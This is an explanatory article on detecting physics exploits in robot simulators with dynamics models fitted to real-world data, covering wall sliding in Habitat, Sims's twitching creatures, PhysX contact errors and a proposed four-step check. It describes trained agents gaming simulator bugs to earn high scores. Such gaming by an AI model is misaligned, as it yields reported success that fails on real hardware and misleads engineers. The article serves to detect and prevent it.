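# Detecting simulator physics exploits with dynamics models learned from real-world data

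## What a physics exploit is and what the check compares

Engineers often train robot controllers in a physics simulation before running them on hardware, because simulated practice is fast and a fall damages nothing. The usual method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the controller by trial and error until it earns a high score. Sometimes that score depends on a mistake in the simulated physics, and the controller fails on a real machine.

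Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation agents on a small wheeled robot in a real room and in a virtual copy of that room in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. In Habitat, an agent that drives into a wall slides along it, whereas the real robot has bump sensors and stops. Agents had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts along paths that ran partly through walls. All but one succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. When the team switched sliding off in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

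One proposed remedy is to detect such behaviour automatically. Engineers would record how the real robot moves, fit a model that predicts its next state from its current state and command, and compare simulated runs with those predictions. They would then inspect any run with many movements to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

### Terms and notation

At each step, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm pushing a puck across a table, with 52 numbers for the state (including joint positions, velocities and the position of the puck) and seven for the action. The triple (s, a, s′) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions from one run is a trajectory. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability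 of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return J, where the return is the sum of the rewards over a run.

The dynamics determine which s′ follows from s and a. Three versions matter here:

- p_sim(s′|s,a), the dynamics of the simulator
- p_real(s′|s,a), the dynamics of the real system
- p_ref(s′|s,a), the reference model, which engineers fit to real measurements

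The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by π(a|s) and p(s′|s,a). If the same policy starts from the same state in the simulator and in reality, the policy terms are identical and cancel:

p_sim(trajectory) / p_real(trajectory) = product over all steps of p_sim(s′|s,a) / p_real(s′|s,a)

Any disagreement therefore appears in individual transitions, so a checker needs only the recorded states and actions, not the policy. This assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affects the motion. If the simulator is deterministic, p_sim assigns all probability to one next state, and the natural measure of disagreement is the residual, the difference between that state and the one the reference model predicts.

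Nobody can write down p_real, so p_ref has to stand in for it. That has a cost, which is easiest to see by splitting the residual:

s′_sim − s′_ref = (s′_sim − s′_real) + (s′_real − s′_ref)

The first bracket is the simulator's error, which the check is meant to expose, and the second is the reference model's own error. The check measures only the sum of the two.

### One step of a physics engine

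A simulator's physics engine computes motion in steps of a few milliseconds. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports steps of 4 ms for RoboTwin and 2 ms for LIBERO, two robot manipulation benchmarks, with tens of physics steps per policy action.

The engine first adds up the forces on each body, such as gravity, motor torques and friction. It then integrates them over the step length h. In a simple scheme, a body with mass m, velocity v and position x under a force f gets a new velocity v′ = v + h·f/m and a new position x′ = x + h·v′. This treats the force as constant during the step, so the result is slightly wrong whenever the force changes, and more so with longer steps. Next comes collision detection: the engine compares the shapes of the bodies and lists the pairs that touch or overlap. Overlaps arise easily, since a moving body jumps from one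 position to the next without passing through the points between. Last, the engine resolves the contacts by computing forces or impulses that push the bodies apart. (The order varies between engines.)

According to Zhou and colleagues, MuJoCo treats a contact as soft and removes an overlap over several steps, whereas PhysX pushes the bodies apart within a single step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. Removing a 20 mm overlap in one 4 ms step takes a speed of 5 m/s, and a real can resting against the side of a basket would not suddenly move that fast. The event may be over before the next camera frame or policy action, in which case a coarse log records only what happened afterwards.

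Errors can enter at any of these stages. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) sorts the visible failures of software built on physics engines into 17 categories. Some apparent errors are deliberate. Simulators and video games commonly allow sliding along walls because it makes manual control smooth, and this is an error only when the simulation represents a robot that stops on contact.

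### A counterfactual definition

A physics exploit is behaviour whose high score depends on an error in the simulated physics and would be lost in the real world. The definition is counterfactual: correct the physics, leave the policy and the reward alone, and score the behaviour again. If J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics p, and p_fix is the simulator with the error corrected, then

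J(π, p_sim) − J(π, p_fix)

measures how much of the score depended on the error.

Kadian and colleagues came close to measuring this. They scored the same policies with sliding on and off, using a metric that gives credit for reaching the goal and reduces it for detours. On a large set of scanned buildings, the three agents trained with sliding scored between 0.56 and 0.66 with it and between 0.32 and 0.36 without it. Only part of this drop came from the motion itself. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even when the agent had slid around an obstacle, which understated the path length and raised the score. The six agents trained without sliding also lost between 0.09 and 0.25 when it was off. They couldn't have learned to exploit sliding, but presumably they also bumped into walls and slid past them. The definition still covers these agents, because it concerns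 what a score depends on, regardless of how that dependence arose.

Physics exploits are easy to confuse with the results of a badly written reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the standard example. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. The simulated physics was correct, since a real tower also moves quickly as it topples. Correcting the engine would therefore not change the score, and a reference model that covered falling towers would rightly accept the behaviour. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. His swimming creatures, by contrast, did exploit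 the physics, by twitching small body parts to gain free energy from integration errors.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment, but one of its cases shows that the line can be unclear. Agents learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II ran out of the zone in which they had control, and the game's competent built-in AI then took over and won for them. The paper counts this as a flaw in the environment because the developers changed the boundary rule. If they had penalised the handover instead, the paper would have counted it as reward hacking. When the possible flaw is in the physics, comparing the behaviour with the real world settles whether the environment was wrong, though this may require a physical test. The paper also describes a simulated humanoid that lay down and propelled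 itself with its hips after its developers removed a rule that ended the run when it fell. Whether that is a physics exploit depends on whether a real body could glide the same way on a real floor.

The other source of confusion is an inaccuracy that the agent does not depend on. In LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or the table, up to 37.7 mm deep. The engine pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s with no robot near them. A reference model should assign these transitions large residuals. Yet the objects come to rest before the policy acts, and the policy they tested succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way, against 94.8% of the rest. Errors can also work against the agent. On five RoboTwin tasks that involve placing objects in containers, the engine flung an object away in 40 of one policy's 44 failures.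 A large residual is evidence that the simulator went wrong at that step, but comparing transitions cannot show whether the agent gained from the error.

### Why optimisation enlarges small errors

A simulator error that would hardly matter for a hand-written controller can dominate the result of a search. Suppose that 1,000 candidate policies are equally good in reality, and that the simulator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Training returns the candidate with the highest score, which on average will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With ten candidates, the figure is about 1.5 points.

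Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator with uncertain parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and draw n versions of it at random. Let Ĵ_n(θ) be the average return, over those n versions, of a policy with parameters θ, and let J(θ) be its true expected return. Even if Ĵ_n(θ) is right on average for every single θ,

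E[max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ)] ≥ max over θ of J(θ)

In every draw, the maximum of Ĵ_n is at least as large as Ĵ_n(θ) for any particular θ, so its average is at least J(θ), including for the best θ. The expected overestimate shrinks as n grows, but increasing n only helps with errors that vary from one version to the next. A bug in the collision code is the same in all n versions, so averaging over more masses and frictions does not remove it.

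Besides selection among candidates, exploits also arise because a policy influences which states it visits. A step that adds a little energy matters little if it happens once, but a policy can repeat it many times. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which one player builds the simulator and the other looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real one.

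The problem first appeared in evolutionary robotics. According to Muratore and colleagues, early work recommended minimal simulations with noise added to the sensors and motors, so that controllers could not rely on small details. The problem recurred in deep reinforcement learning. In 2017, Peng and colleagues cited earlier observations that such policies exploit quirks of the simulator to do things that are infeasible in reality. Dharna and colleagues describe hide-and-seek agents, trained in MuJoCo, that surfed on boxes and pushed ramps out through the walls. The problem also occurs with other search methods. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) reports using a language model to guide a search for better solar collector shapes. The first runs scored extremely well with tiers that floated unattached in the air and with designs that exploited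 the coarseness of the optics simulator.

Learned models, including p_ref, can be exploited in the same way. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the game. A reference model used only to check finished trajectories is less exposed, because nothing is being optimized to exploit its errors. It loses that protection once the results of the check are used in training.

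### The check in four steps

Engineers first collect transitions from the real system and train p_ref on them. Accuracy on held-out recordings is a weak guarantee that p_ref will be accurate elsewhere, as *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows for a four-legged robot. Its rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings well, but none of the 10,000 recorded rows was a fall. Policies trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes run outside those simulators. The states and commands in the imagined episodes were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a working policy. An exploit is likely to take a robot into states that nobody has recorded, where the second bracket of the residual can be much larger than the first.

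In the second step, the policy runs in the simulator and the checker scores each transition by how improbable it is under p_ref, for instance using −log p_ref(s′|s,a) or the size of the residual relative to the model's usual error. It then combines these scores into one implausibility score for the trajectory. The way it combines them determines which exploits it can catch, because averaging dilutes a glitch that lasts one step, while taking the maximum misses a small energy gain that continues for the whole run.

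Third, the checker needs a threshold. Every simulator differs somewhat from reality, so there are residuals even for an honest policy, meaning one whose success doesn't depend on a physics error. Engineers can score many runs of honest policies and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of those scores, so that about one honest run in a hundred triggers a false alarm.

The fourth step is to rerun the flagged behaviour with corrected physics, in another engine, or on the robot, and see whether it still succeeds. The rerun is needed because a flag doesn't show whether the score depended on the flagged physics.

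### How much of the check exists

A literature search in December 2026 found no published test of these four steps together. The steps exist separately, and most come from work on getting policies to run on real robots.

Google Research's *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes SimGAN, a fitting method that learns a better simulator from a few real trajectories so that engineers can refine the controller in it. AIhub's *Maintaining the illusion of reality* (2020) describes DARC, a scoring method that learns to penalise simulated actions whose results the real world would not reproduce, such as driving through a real obstacle that is missing from the simulator. This penalty is close to an implausibility score, although its purpose is to steer training.

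*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) reports error rates for a detection threshold. Its detector compares a short window of movement with a normal one and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores for normal pairs. When trained in one simulator and tested in another, it gave false alarms on 1% of normal windows on flat ground and at most 7% on rough ground. It missed a few percent of abnormal windows on flat ground and one in five on rough ground. A threshold can therefore stay roughly accurate when the physics engine changes. But the abnormal windows came from altered physical parameters, not from an agent exploiting the simulator, and an alarm starts a round of retraining.

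Related work checks the physics engine itself. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) uses quantities that stay constant under correct dynamics to trace faults to a wrong parameter. The method suits comparisons between simulators or software versions but, according to the paper's limitations section, does not cover arbitrary hardware logs.

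Zhou and colleagues built the nearest thing to a working detector. Their tool flags objects that leave a contact faster than the robot or gravity could have moved them, then reruns the episode with one solver setting changed. Of 19 successful episodes with such an event, 10 failed in the rerun, so those 10 successes depended on the simulator's error. The tool uses hand-set rules about speed and distance, not a model fitted to real data. The events also look like accidents. In one, the engine throws a can out of a basket and the can happens to land back in it. These results therefore don't show how well a detector would work against a policy that had learned to produce such events.

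## What physics exploits leave in the recorded trajectory

How easily a check can find an exploit depends on which part of the physics engine fails. Some errors throw an object across the room in a single step, while others add a fraction of a percent of energy per step and become noticeable only when the energy is totaled over the whole run. Detection also depends on what the log records, because a few exploits leave every position and velocity looking normal.

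### Integration errors

Karl Sims's twitching swimmers got their free energy from the integration step. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. The plainest version of this method moves a body with its old velocity and then updates the velocity:

x′ = x + h·v

v′ = v + h·f/m

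Suppose that a limb swings back and forth like a mass on a spring, with angular frequency ω, so that the force is f = −mω²x. Putting this into the two equations gives an exact result: every step multiplies the limb's total energy by 1 + (hω)². With a 10 ms step, a limb that swings once per second gains 0.4% per step. A limb that twitches ten times per second gains 39% per step, because the gain grows with the square of the frequency. Light limbs can reverse direction quickly, which is presumably why the creatures twitched small parts. (Moving the body with its new velocity, as in the scheme described earlier, prevents this steady growth.)

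The slow swing is harder to detect. If it reaches 10 cm to each side, the position error in one step is at most 0.2 mm, which could easily be too small to distinguish from the reference model's own error. After one second, or 100 steps, the limb has 48% more energy than it started with, while a real limb in water would have lost some. Motors can legitimately add energy, so a check has to compare the gain with the work the motors did, which requires a log that includes the joint torques.

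### Missed contacts

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used shorter time steps only for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the ground between time steps before the simulator detected a contact. The simulator pushed the cells out with an upward force, which added enough energy for the robots to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. In response, the team increased the damping at ground contacts, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

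A missed contact can add energy to a simulation. For example, a 1 kg block falling towards the floor at 4 m/s has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1 × 4² = 8 J. The engine treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, which pushes on anything below the surface. If the block is just above the floor when a 20 ms step begins, the engine finds no contact, applies no spring force and moves the block to 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 m below the surface. At that depth the spring stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.08² = 32 J, four times the block's kinetic energy.

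A spring compressed by 0.08 m stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.08² = 32 J. A real block would have slowed down while compressing the floor, but this one is still moving at 4 m/s. It now has 40 J in total, so the spring pushes it back out of the floor at √(2 × 40 / 1) ≈ 8.9 m/s. With a 1 ms step, the block sinks only 4 mm, gains 0.08 J and leaves at about 4.02 m/s.

The figure of 8.9 m/s depends on the optimistic assumption that the engine computes the rest of the contact accurately with a 20 ms step. If the engine applies the initial spring force of 800 N for one full step, the block moves upward at 12 m/s.

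With accurate contact forces, the block gains at most k·h²/m times its original energy, where k is the contact stiffness, h is the time step and m is the block's mass. Halving the step therefore cuts the maximum gain to a quarter. The maximum is 4 times the original energy at 20 ms and 0.01 times at 1 ms. The block only gains the maximum if it is just above the floor when the step begins. Averaged over all possible timings, the gain is a third as large, so a policy that learns to time its contacts can gain three times as much as one that lands at random.

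A real block can't leave a passive floor faster than it arrived. At 20 ms, the reference model should therefore predict a rebound of at most 4 m/s, and one bounce produces a residual of at least 4.9 m/s. At 1 ms, the excess is only 0.02 m/s, which is hard to distinguish from a small error in the estimate of the floor's bounciness. The excess becomes visible over repeated bounces, because gaining 1% more energy per bounce doubles the energy after 70 bounces if nothing damps the motion.

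### False and absent contacts

An engine can also compute a contact between shapes that aren't touching. Zhou and colleagues traced the cans that flew out of RoboTwin's baskets to this error. In one episode, a can was drifting at 0.2 m/s inside the basket when PhysX computed that it was deep inside the basket wall. Within one 4 ms step, the can was moving at 22 m/s and had gained 2.4 J, with no part of the robot touching it. In the episodes they traced, the shapes that PhysX treated as overlapping by about 2 cm were typically 15 mm apart.

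The cause was a fixed threshold in the routine that measures distances between shapes. The routine treats triangles below this threshold as degenerate, and the small pieces that make up a thin wall fell below it. With the much smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, the number of scripted can-task demonstrations with such an event fell from 18 to 1.

The way an engine removes an overlap affects how visible the error is. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 overlapping positions without a robot. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings ejected it in 91% of them, at a median speed of 8.8 m/s. MuJoCo with its default settings ejected it in 5%, at a median speed of 0.56 m/s, because it spread the correction over about 39 ms. A threshold tuned to fast ejections in PhysX could miss the same overlap in MuJoCo.

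In other cases, the contact that should stop an object is missing. Dharna and colleagues explain that the hide-and-seek agents got ramps through the walls by pushing the ramps into a corner at just the right angle. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports a similar fault in simulators written by coding agents. Some collision shapes appeared in the rendered images and passed the project's audits but had no physical effect.

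Errors like these show up in objects' positions. A solid object cannot be inside a wall, however it got there, so checking whether shapes overlap can find the error without a dynamics model. A learned reference model is less suitable because no real recording contains an object inside a wall, so the model's predictions there are arbitrary. The overlap can also be brief, since a ramp behaves normally once it is outside the wall.

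Aggarwal and Welleck try to find such faults before training starts. In each of three rounds, an auditing agent reads the simulator's code and looks for permitted robot actions that cause non-finite values, sudden gains of energy or impossible motion. Non-finite values are the easiest to catch, because a program can test for them directly.

### Faulty collision response

Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the code that detects and resolves collisions. If two parts of a creature's body touched at their corners in a certain way, the engine launched the whole creature into the air.

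Forces between parts of the same body come in equal and opposite pairs, so they can't change its total momentum. A creature can gain upward momentum only by pushing against something else, in this case the ground. The exploit therefore appears within a single transition, as upward momentum that the force from the ground doesn't explain. It is harder to find by looking at each body part separately, because limbs also accelerate sharply in a legitimate jump.

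Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours describes hide-and-seek seekers that launched themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The recorded trajectory would again show a sudden vertical speed. A real ramp can convert a runner's speed into height, but without a push-off the gain is at most v²/2g, or about 0.8 m at 4 m/s.

### Wrong forces

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for the brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force too large for the program to store, so the value overflowed to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, so a force of zero scored nearly perfectly.

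A log of this exploit would look different depending on where the program used the wrong number. If the program also used it to move the aircraft, the aircraft would fail to slow down with the brake fully applied, and the residual would be large. If only the scoring used it, the aircraft would stop violently, and every position and velocity would be correct for the true force. The error would then appear only in the recorded force, and finding it would require checking whether that force equals mass times acceleration.

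Exploits of unrealistic friction are less dramatic. *Closing the Reality Gap* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) describes training a five-fingered robot hand to grasp objects. Policies trained to pick objects up from a table often exploited unrealistic friction, for example by holding an object in a precarious pinch between two fingers, and such grasps fail on real hardware. The team changed the task so that objects fall into an open palm, which encourages the hand to close around them. The paper gives no count of how often the pinches occurred or failed.

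Such a grasp leaves a trajectory in which the object stays still when it should slip. Suppose two fingers each press on an object with a force of 0.7 times its weight. If the simulated friction coefficient is 1, friction can support up to 1.4 times the weight and the object stays put. If the real coefficient is 0.5, friction can support only 0.7 times the weight, and the object accelerates downwards at 0.3g, or about 2.9 m/s². Over a 20 ms transition, the simulated and real objects diverge by about 0.06 m/s in velocity and 0.6 mm in position.

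In reality the object would fall more than 30 cm in half a second. A check that works one transition at a time never predicts that fall, because it starts each prediction from the simulated state, in which the object is still at rest. The residual therefore stays at 0.06 m/s for the whole run, but the exploit is detectable because the residual always points downwards. If the model's own errors are random, averaging over 100 transitions makes them ten times smaller and leaves the 0.06 m/s intact. Averaging would not remove the error of a model that is consistently wrong about friction.

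Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme version in RoboLab, another manipulation benchmark. Their rule flags an episode if an object touches only the robot's fingers half a second after the gripper opens and then moves at least 10 cm with them. It flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The team checked 20 of these by eye, and in 10 the object was stuck to the open gripper or passed through it. An object hanging from one open finger should fall with the full acceleration of gravity but doesn't, so the residual per transition is about three times that of the pinch.

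### Movement rules that no robot could follow

Sometimes the engine computes the physics correctly but the environment gives the agent an impossible way to move. In the hide-and-seek environment of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents are spheres that move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground. An agent can also grab an object, which binds the two together. Seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box, grab the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter by pushing themselves along.

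A real robot can't propel a box it is standing on, for the same reason that a person can't move a cart by pushing on it from inside. The exploit appears in every transition of the ride as horizontal momentum that the floor didn't supply. But the agent moves much as it would on the ground, so a reference model that predicts its motion from only its own state and action may show no unusual error. The model's input also has to indicate that the agent is standing on the box.

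Summary statistics show little sign of an exploit. Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved during the game, and box movement rose only slightly when surfing appeared. Surfing also appeared late, after 380 million episodes, so a check on an early version of the agents would have found nothing. The team had expected the last strategy to be hiders locking the ramps away, which emerged more than 200 million episodes earlier.

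The robots in NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The exploit is visible in the robot's height over time. One wiggle might pass for a stumble or a hop, but rising for several seconds with nothing underneath is clearly impossible. Neither these robots nor the hide-and-seek spheres have a real counterpart, so engineers would have no measurements to fit a reference model to and would have to rely on general rules such as conservation of momentum.

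Some simulator-dependent behaviour leaves no physical trace. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents asked to write a robot controller may treat the simulator as a complete description of the task. They might then rely on its contact behaviour, its numerical regularities, or state variables that a real robot can't measure. The paper describes this as a risk, not an observed result. A controller that reads an object's exact position from the simulator's memory can fail on a real robot even if all its simulated motions are physically ordinary, so comparing transitions would not reveal the problem.

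### Wall sliding in Habitat

The best-measured exploit is wall sliding in Habitat, because Kadian and colleagues ran the same agents in simulation and in reality. They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. Each layout had five episodes of driving between five waypoints, and each of the nine agents ran every episode three times. This made 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot, and the robot runs took 40.5 hours.

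An agent could drive forward 0.25 m, turn by 30° or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 m of the goal. The nine agents combined three kinds of vision (a colour camera, a depth camera, and depth estimated from colour images) with three training set-ups. One set-up allowed sliding, while the other two had sliding switched off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements.

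To measure how well simulation predicts reality, the team used what it calls the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. If agent i scores s_i in simulation and r_i on the robot, this is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are averages over all agents. A value of 1 means the real scores increase linearly with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

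The coefficient of 0.18 for success rates came from the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, which had sliding on. It was low partly because success rates in simulation were near perfect, leaving hardly any differences to compare with the real results. For the metric that also penalises detours, the coefficient was 0.603.

The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of movement noise. The best combination was no sliding and no noise, which produced the 0.844 for success and raised the coefficient for the detour metric to 0.875. The competition settings also had no noise, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. On the detour metric, the simulated scores put nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order with sliding on, and five with it off. The average difference between an agent's simulated and real scores on that metric fell from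 0.14 to 0.05. The team chose the settings using the same nine agents and room that it used to report the result, so the correlation could be lower with other agents or rooms.

Sliding is a deliberate feature that is also on by default in the simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab. It still counts as a physics exploit here because any advantage from it disappears on a robot that stops at walls.

The agents trained with sliding still scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the detour metric on the robot, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. The agents trained with sliding lost the extra score it gave them in the simulator. The colour-camera agent, for example, scored 0.80 in the simulator with sliding on, 0.64 with it off and 0.61 in reality. A policy can therefore exploit the physics and still be fairly good at the task, so correctly flagging an exploit doesn't imply that the policy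 will fail on hardware.

Kadian and colleagues didn't score individual transitions, but a slide should be easy to see in one. Suppose an agent touching a wall tries to drive 0.25 m forward at an angle of 30° to the wall, and the engine keeps only the part of the motion parallel to it. The simulated agent moves 0.25 × cos 30° ≈ 0.22 m, while the real robot stays where it is. That difference is about three times the 7 cm error in the robot's measured position.

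The reference model can predict that the robot will stop at the wall only if its input includes the distance to the wall. Without that distance, the slide looks like a slightly short step in a slightly odd direction. The training data must also contain collisions, which engineers have good reason to avoid. Kadian and colleagues, for example, limited each episode to 40 collisions to protect the robot.

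### Traces and ease of detection

The ratings in the table are estimates based on how each exploit works, since nobody appears to have measured how often a learned reference model catches each type.

| Exploit type | Visible trace | Expected ease of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error (Sims's swimmers) | Energy rises by more than the work the motors did | Hard in one transition unless the motion is very fast; easier over a whole run if the log includes torques |
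| Missed contact (Cheney's soft robots) | A body sinks into a surface and leaves faster than it arrived | Easy with long simulation steps; hard with short ones unless the bounces repeat |
| False contact (RoboTwin's can) | An object at rest suddenly moves fast with no robot contact | Easy in PhysX; harder in engines that remove overlaps slowly |
| Absent contact (ramps pushed through walls) | Solid objects overlap, or one appears on the far side of a wall | Easy with a comparison of shapes; unreliable with a learned model |
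| Faulty collision response (Sims's jumpers) | The whole body gains momentum that the ground didn't supply | Easy in one transition if the check uses total momentum |
| Numerical overflow (Feldt's brake) | The recorded force is zero during violent braking | Easy if the log includes forces; possibly invisible if it doesn't |
| Excess friction (two-finger pinches) | An object stays still when it should slip | Hard; the residual is small but always points the same way |
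| Sticking (RoboLab's open gripper) | An object moves with a gripper that isn't holding it | Moderate in one transition; easy within a second |
| Wall climbing (NERO) | Height keeps increasing without support | Moderate in one transition; easy over a few seconds |
| Force without a reaction (box surfing) | Agent and box speed up together without a push from the floor | Moderate; the model must know that the agent is on the box |
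| Wall sliding (Habitat) | The agent moves along a wall after hitting it | Easy in one transition if the real data include collisions and the state includes the walls |

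## Fitting the reference model to real data

A reference model can catch wall sliding only if engineers have recorded a real robot hitting a wall and the model's input includes the robot's distance from the wall. Catching other exploits requires similar data and inputs. Before checking any simulated run, engineers have to decide what to record, how much of the physics to learn from the recordings, how far ahead to train the model to predict, and how to estimate the model's error.

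### What to record

The recording of the real system and the log of the simulated run must contain the same quantities, sampled at the same rate. Most robots measure their joint angles and speeds. Measuring the body's position usually requires cameras around the room, and few robots have sensors for joint torque or the force under a foot.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues collected data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog whose joints measure torque. A simple controller moved the feet in sine waves while people disturbed the robot by hand, and the researchers recorded each joint's torque, its speed and the difference between its target and actual angles. Because the robot has 12 identical motors, less than four minutes of recording at 400 Hz gave more than a million samples. The foot movements ranged from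 1 to 25 Hz because models trained on a narrower range of frequencies oscillated unnaturally.

The recorded motion doesn't have to come from a trained policy. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) drove a robot arm with square waves, sine waves and random commands to cover more states than a policy would visit. Coverage matters even more for a model that checks for exploits, since an exploit may look nothing like the behaviour that engineers had in mind.

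Violent motion is difficult to record because it can damage the robot. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used motion capture to record a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicking and jumping. Tests in simulation had suggested that a correction for all 23 joints would need more than 400 recorded motions. But the motors overheated and two robots broke, so the team settled for 100 motions and a correction for the four ankle joints.

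Simulating contact accurately requires more precise measurements than most sensors provide. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Contact-UAN* that raising the body of a MuJoCo model of the G1 by 2 mm roughly halves the force between the foot and the floor. If engineers copy the measured height into the simulator, the simulated forces start out wrong, and a model trained on the difference between simulated and real motion learns to correct the starting position instead of errors in the physics. The team instead used a network that takes joint and body-rotation data and estimates the foot position at which the simulator would reproduce the real contact force.

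Timing errors can do similar damage. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes published evaluation code that paired each robot state with the command from one step too early, which raised the measured one-step error by 55%. In a checker, the same mistake would add to the residual of every transition, whether or not it exploits the simulator.

### How much of the physics to learn

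Engineers can learn the whole next state from data, or they can keep the simulator and learn only what it gets wrong. If f_sim(s, a) is the next state that the simulator computes, the reference model's prediction s′_ref can take three forms:

- a full forward model: s′_ref = f(s, a)
- an added correction: s′_ref = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)
- a corrected command: s′_ref = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Engineers fit f, g or Δ to real measurements. Subtracting each prediction from the simulator's own result gives the residual:

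- full forward model: f_sim(s, a) − f(s, a)
- added correction: −g(s, a)
- corrected command: f_sim(s, a) − f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Only the full forward model is independent of the engine it checks. If the reference model is the simulator plus a learned correction, the residual is the correction with its sign reversed, so the check can find only the errors that the correction has learned. If the reference model is the simulator with corrected commands, the residual is zero whenever changing the command doesn't change the motion. For example, when PhysX throws a can out of a basket while no part of the robot is touching the can, the corrected simulator throws it in exactly the same way.

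The Robotic World Model, a neural network that imitates a newer version of ANYmal, is a full forward model. It takes the last 32 states and commands and predicts the change in 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. In principle it could reveal any exploit that makes these numbers change unrealistically, such as a sudden launch from the floor. But none of the 45 numbers describes the surroundings, so walking through a wall would produce the same numbers as ordinary walking. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds that learned models of this kind are often tied to the tasks in their training data and rarely let users set the geometry of a scene. A model trained in one room may therefore be useless in another.

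*Data-Efficient Learning for Complex and Real-Time Physical Problem Solving using Augmented Simulation* (Ota, Jha and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulator with an added correction to steer a marble through a circular maze on a tilting platform. The researchers recorded the real marble, reset the simulator to each recorded state, applied the recorded command and compared the results. They first set four friction parameters to bring the simulated marble as close as possible to the real one, then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between data points, to the remaining error. The system learned to solve the maze within a few minutes of real practice.

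A checker built this way could reveal a marble that rolls with the wrong friction, but it is worse at catching exploits in unfamiliar states. Many Gaussian processes predict a correction close to zero far from their data, so the residual there would also be close to zero and the checker would miss the exploit. The version that Ota and colleagues used extrapolates linearly from its data, which is no more reliable in those states. A full forward model is more likely to flag legitimate behaviour, because its predictions in unfamiliar states are arbitrary and produce large residuals even when nothing is being exploited.

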